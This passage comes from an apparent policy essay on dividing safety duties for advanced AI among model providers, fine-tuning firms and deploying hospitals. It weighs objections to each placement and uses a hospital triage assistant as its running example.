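The original FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, already concentrated on the largest developers and varied their duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That approach suits the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon, because a few companies have most of the knowledge and testing staff. It would do little for a patient whom an AI system puts in the wrong queue, because the hospital and the system's builder hold much of the necessary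 evidence.

### Objections to each placement

If the model provider were responsible for everything its customers did, it might protect itself by forbidding all modification or reading customers' confidential data. Supporters of upstream duties can reply that the provider need only be responsible for dangers the model would pose in any product, and disclose the failures it knows about. This reply is persuasive for models on the provider's own servers. For published weights, the provider has to deal with those dangers before release, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

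Modifiers object to the cost. Many are small, and a firm that can afford to fine-tune a model may be unable to afford a full safety case. If one were required, some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules because they believed no regulator would find them. Exempting small firms would not solve this, since removing a safeguard can cost little enough for a small firm to afford. It would be better to limit the duty, so that a modifier only has to repeat a short set of the provider's tests and argue that its own changes are safe.

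A hospital can object that it would be responsible for a model it cannot inspect or repair. In practice, the blame might then fall on a nurse, as it fell on the driver in Arizona. But only the hospital can measure how many bad ratings its nurses catch at night. Its duty could therefore cover its own staff, patients and procedures, provided the law also required its suppliers to disclose the evidence it needed.

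Dividing the duties among all the parties avoids asking any of them to do the impossible, but each may assume that another has dealt with a hazard, as happened with the Nimrod. Defenders of this approach can point to linked safety cases and records of who has each task as safeguards. Someone has to maintain the record and follow up on any unassigned task. For the triage assistant, the builder could do this for the product, and each hospital could add the tasks that depend on its own wards.
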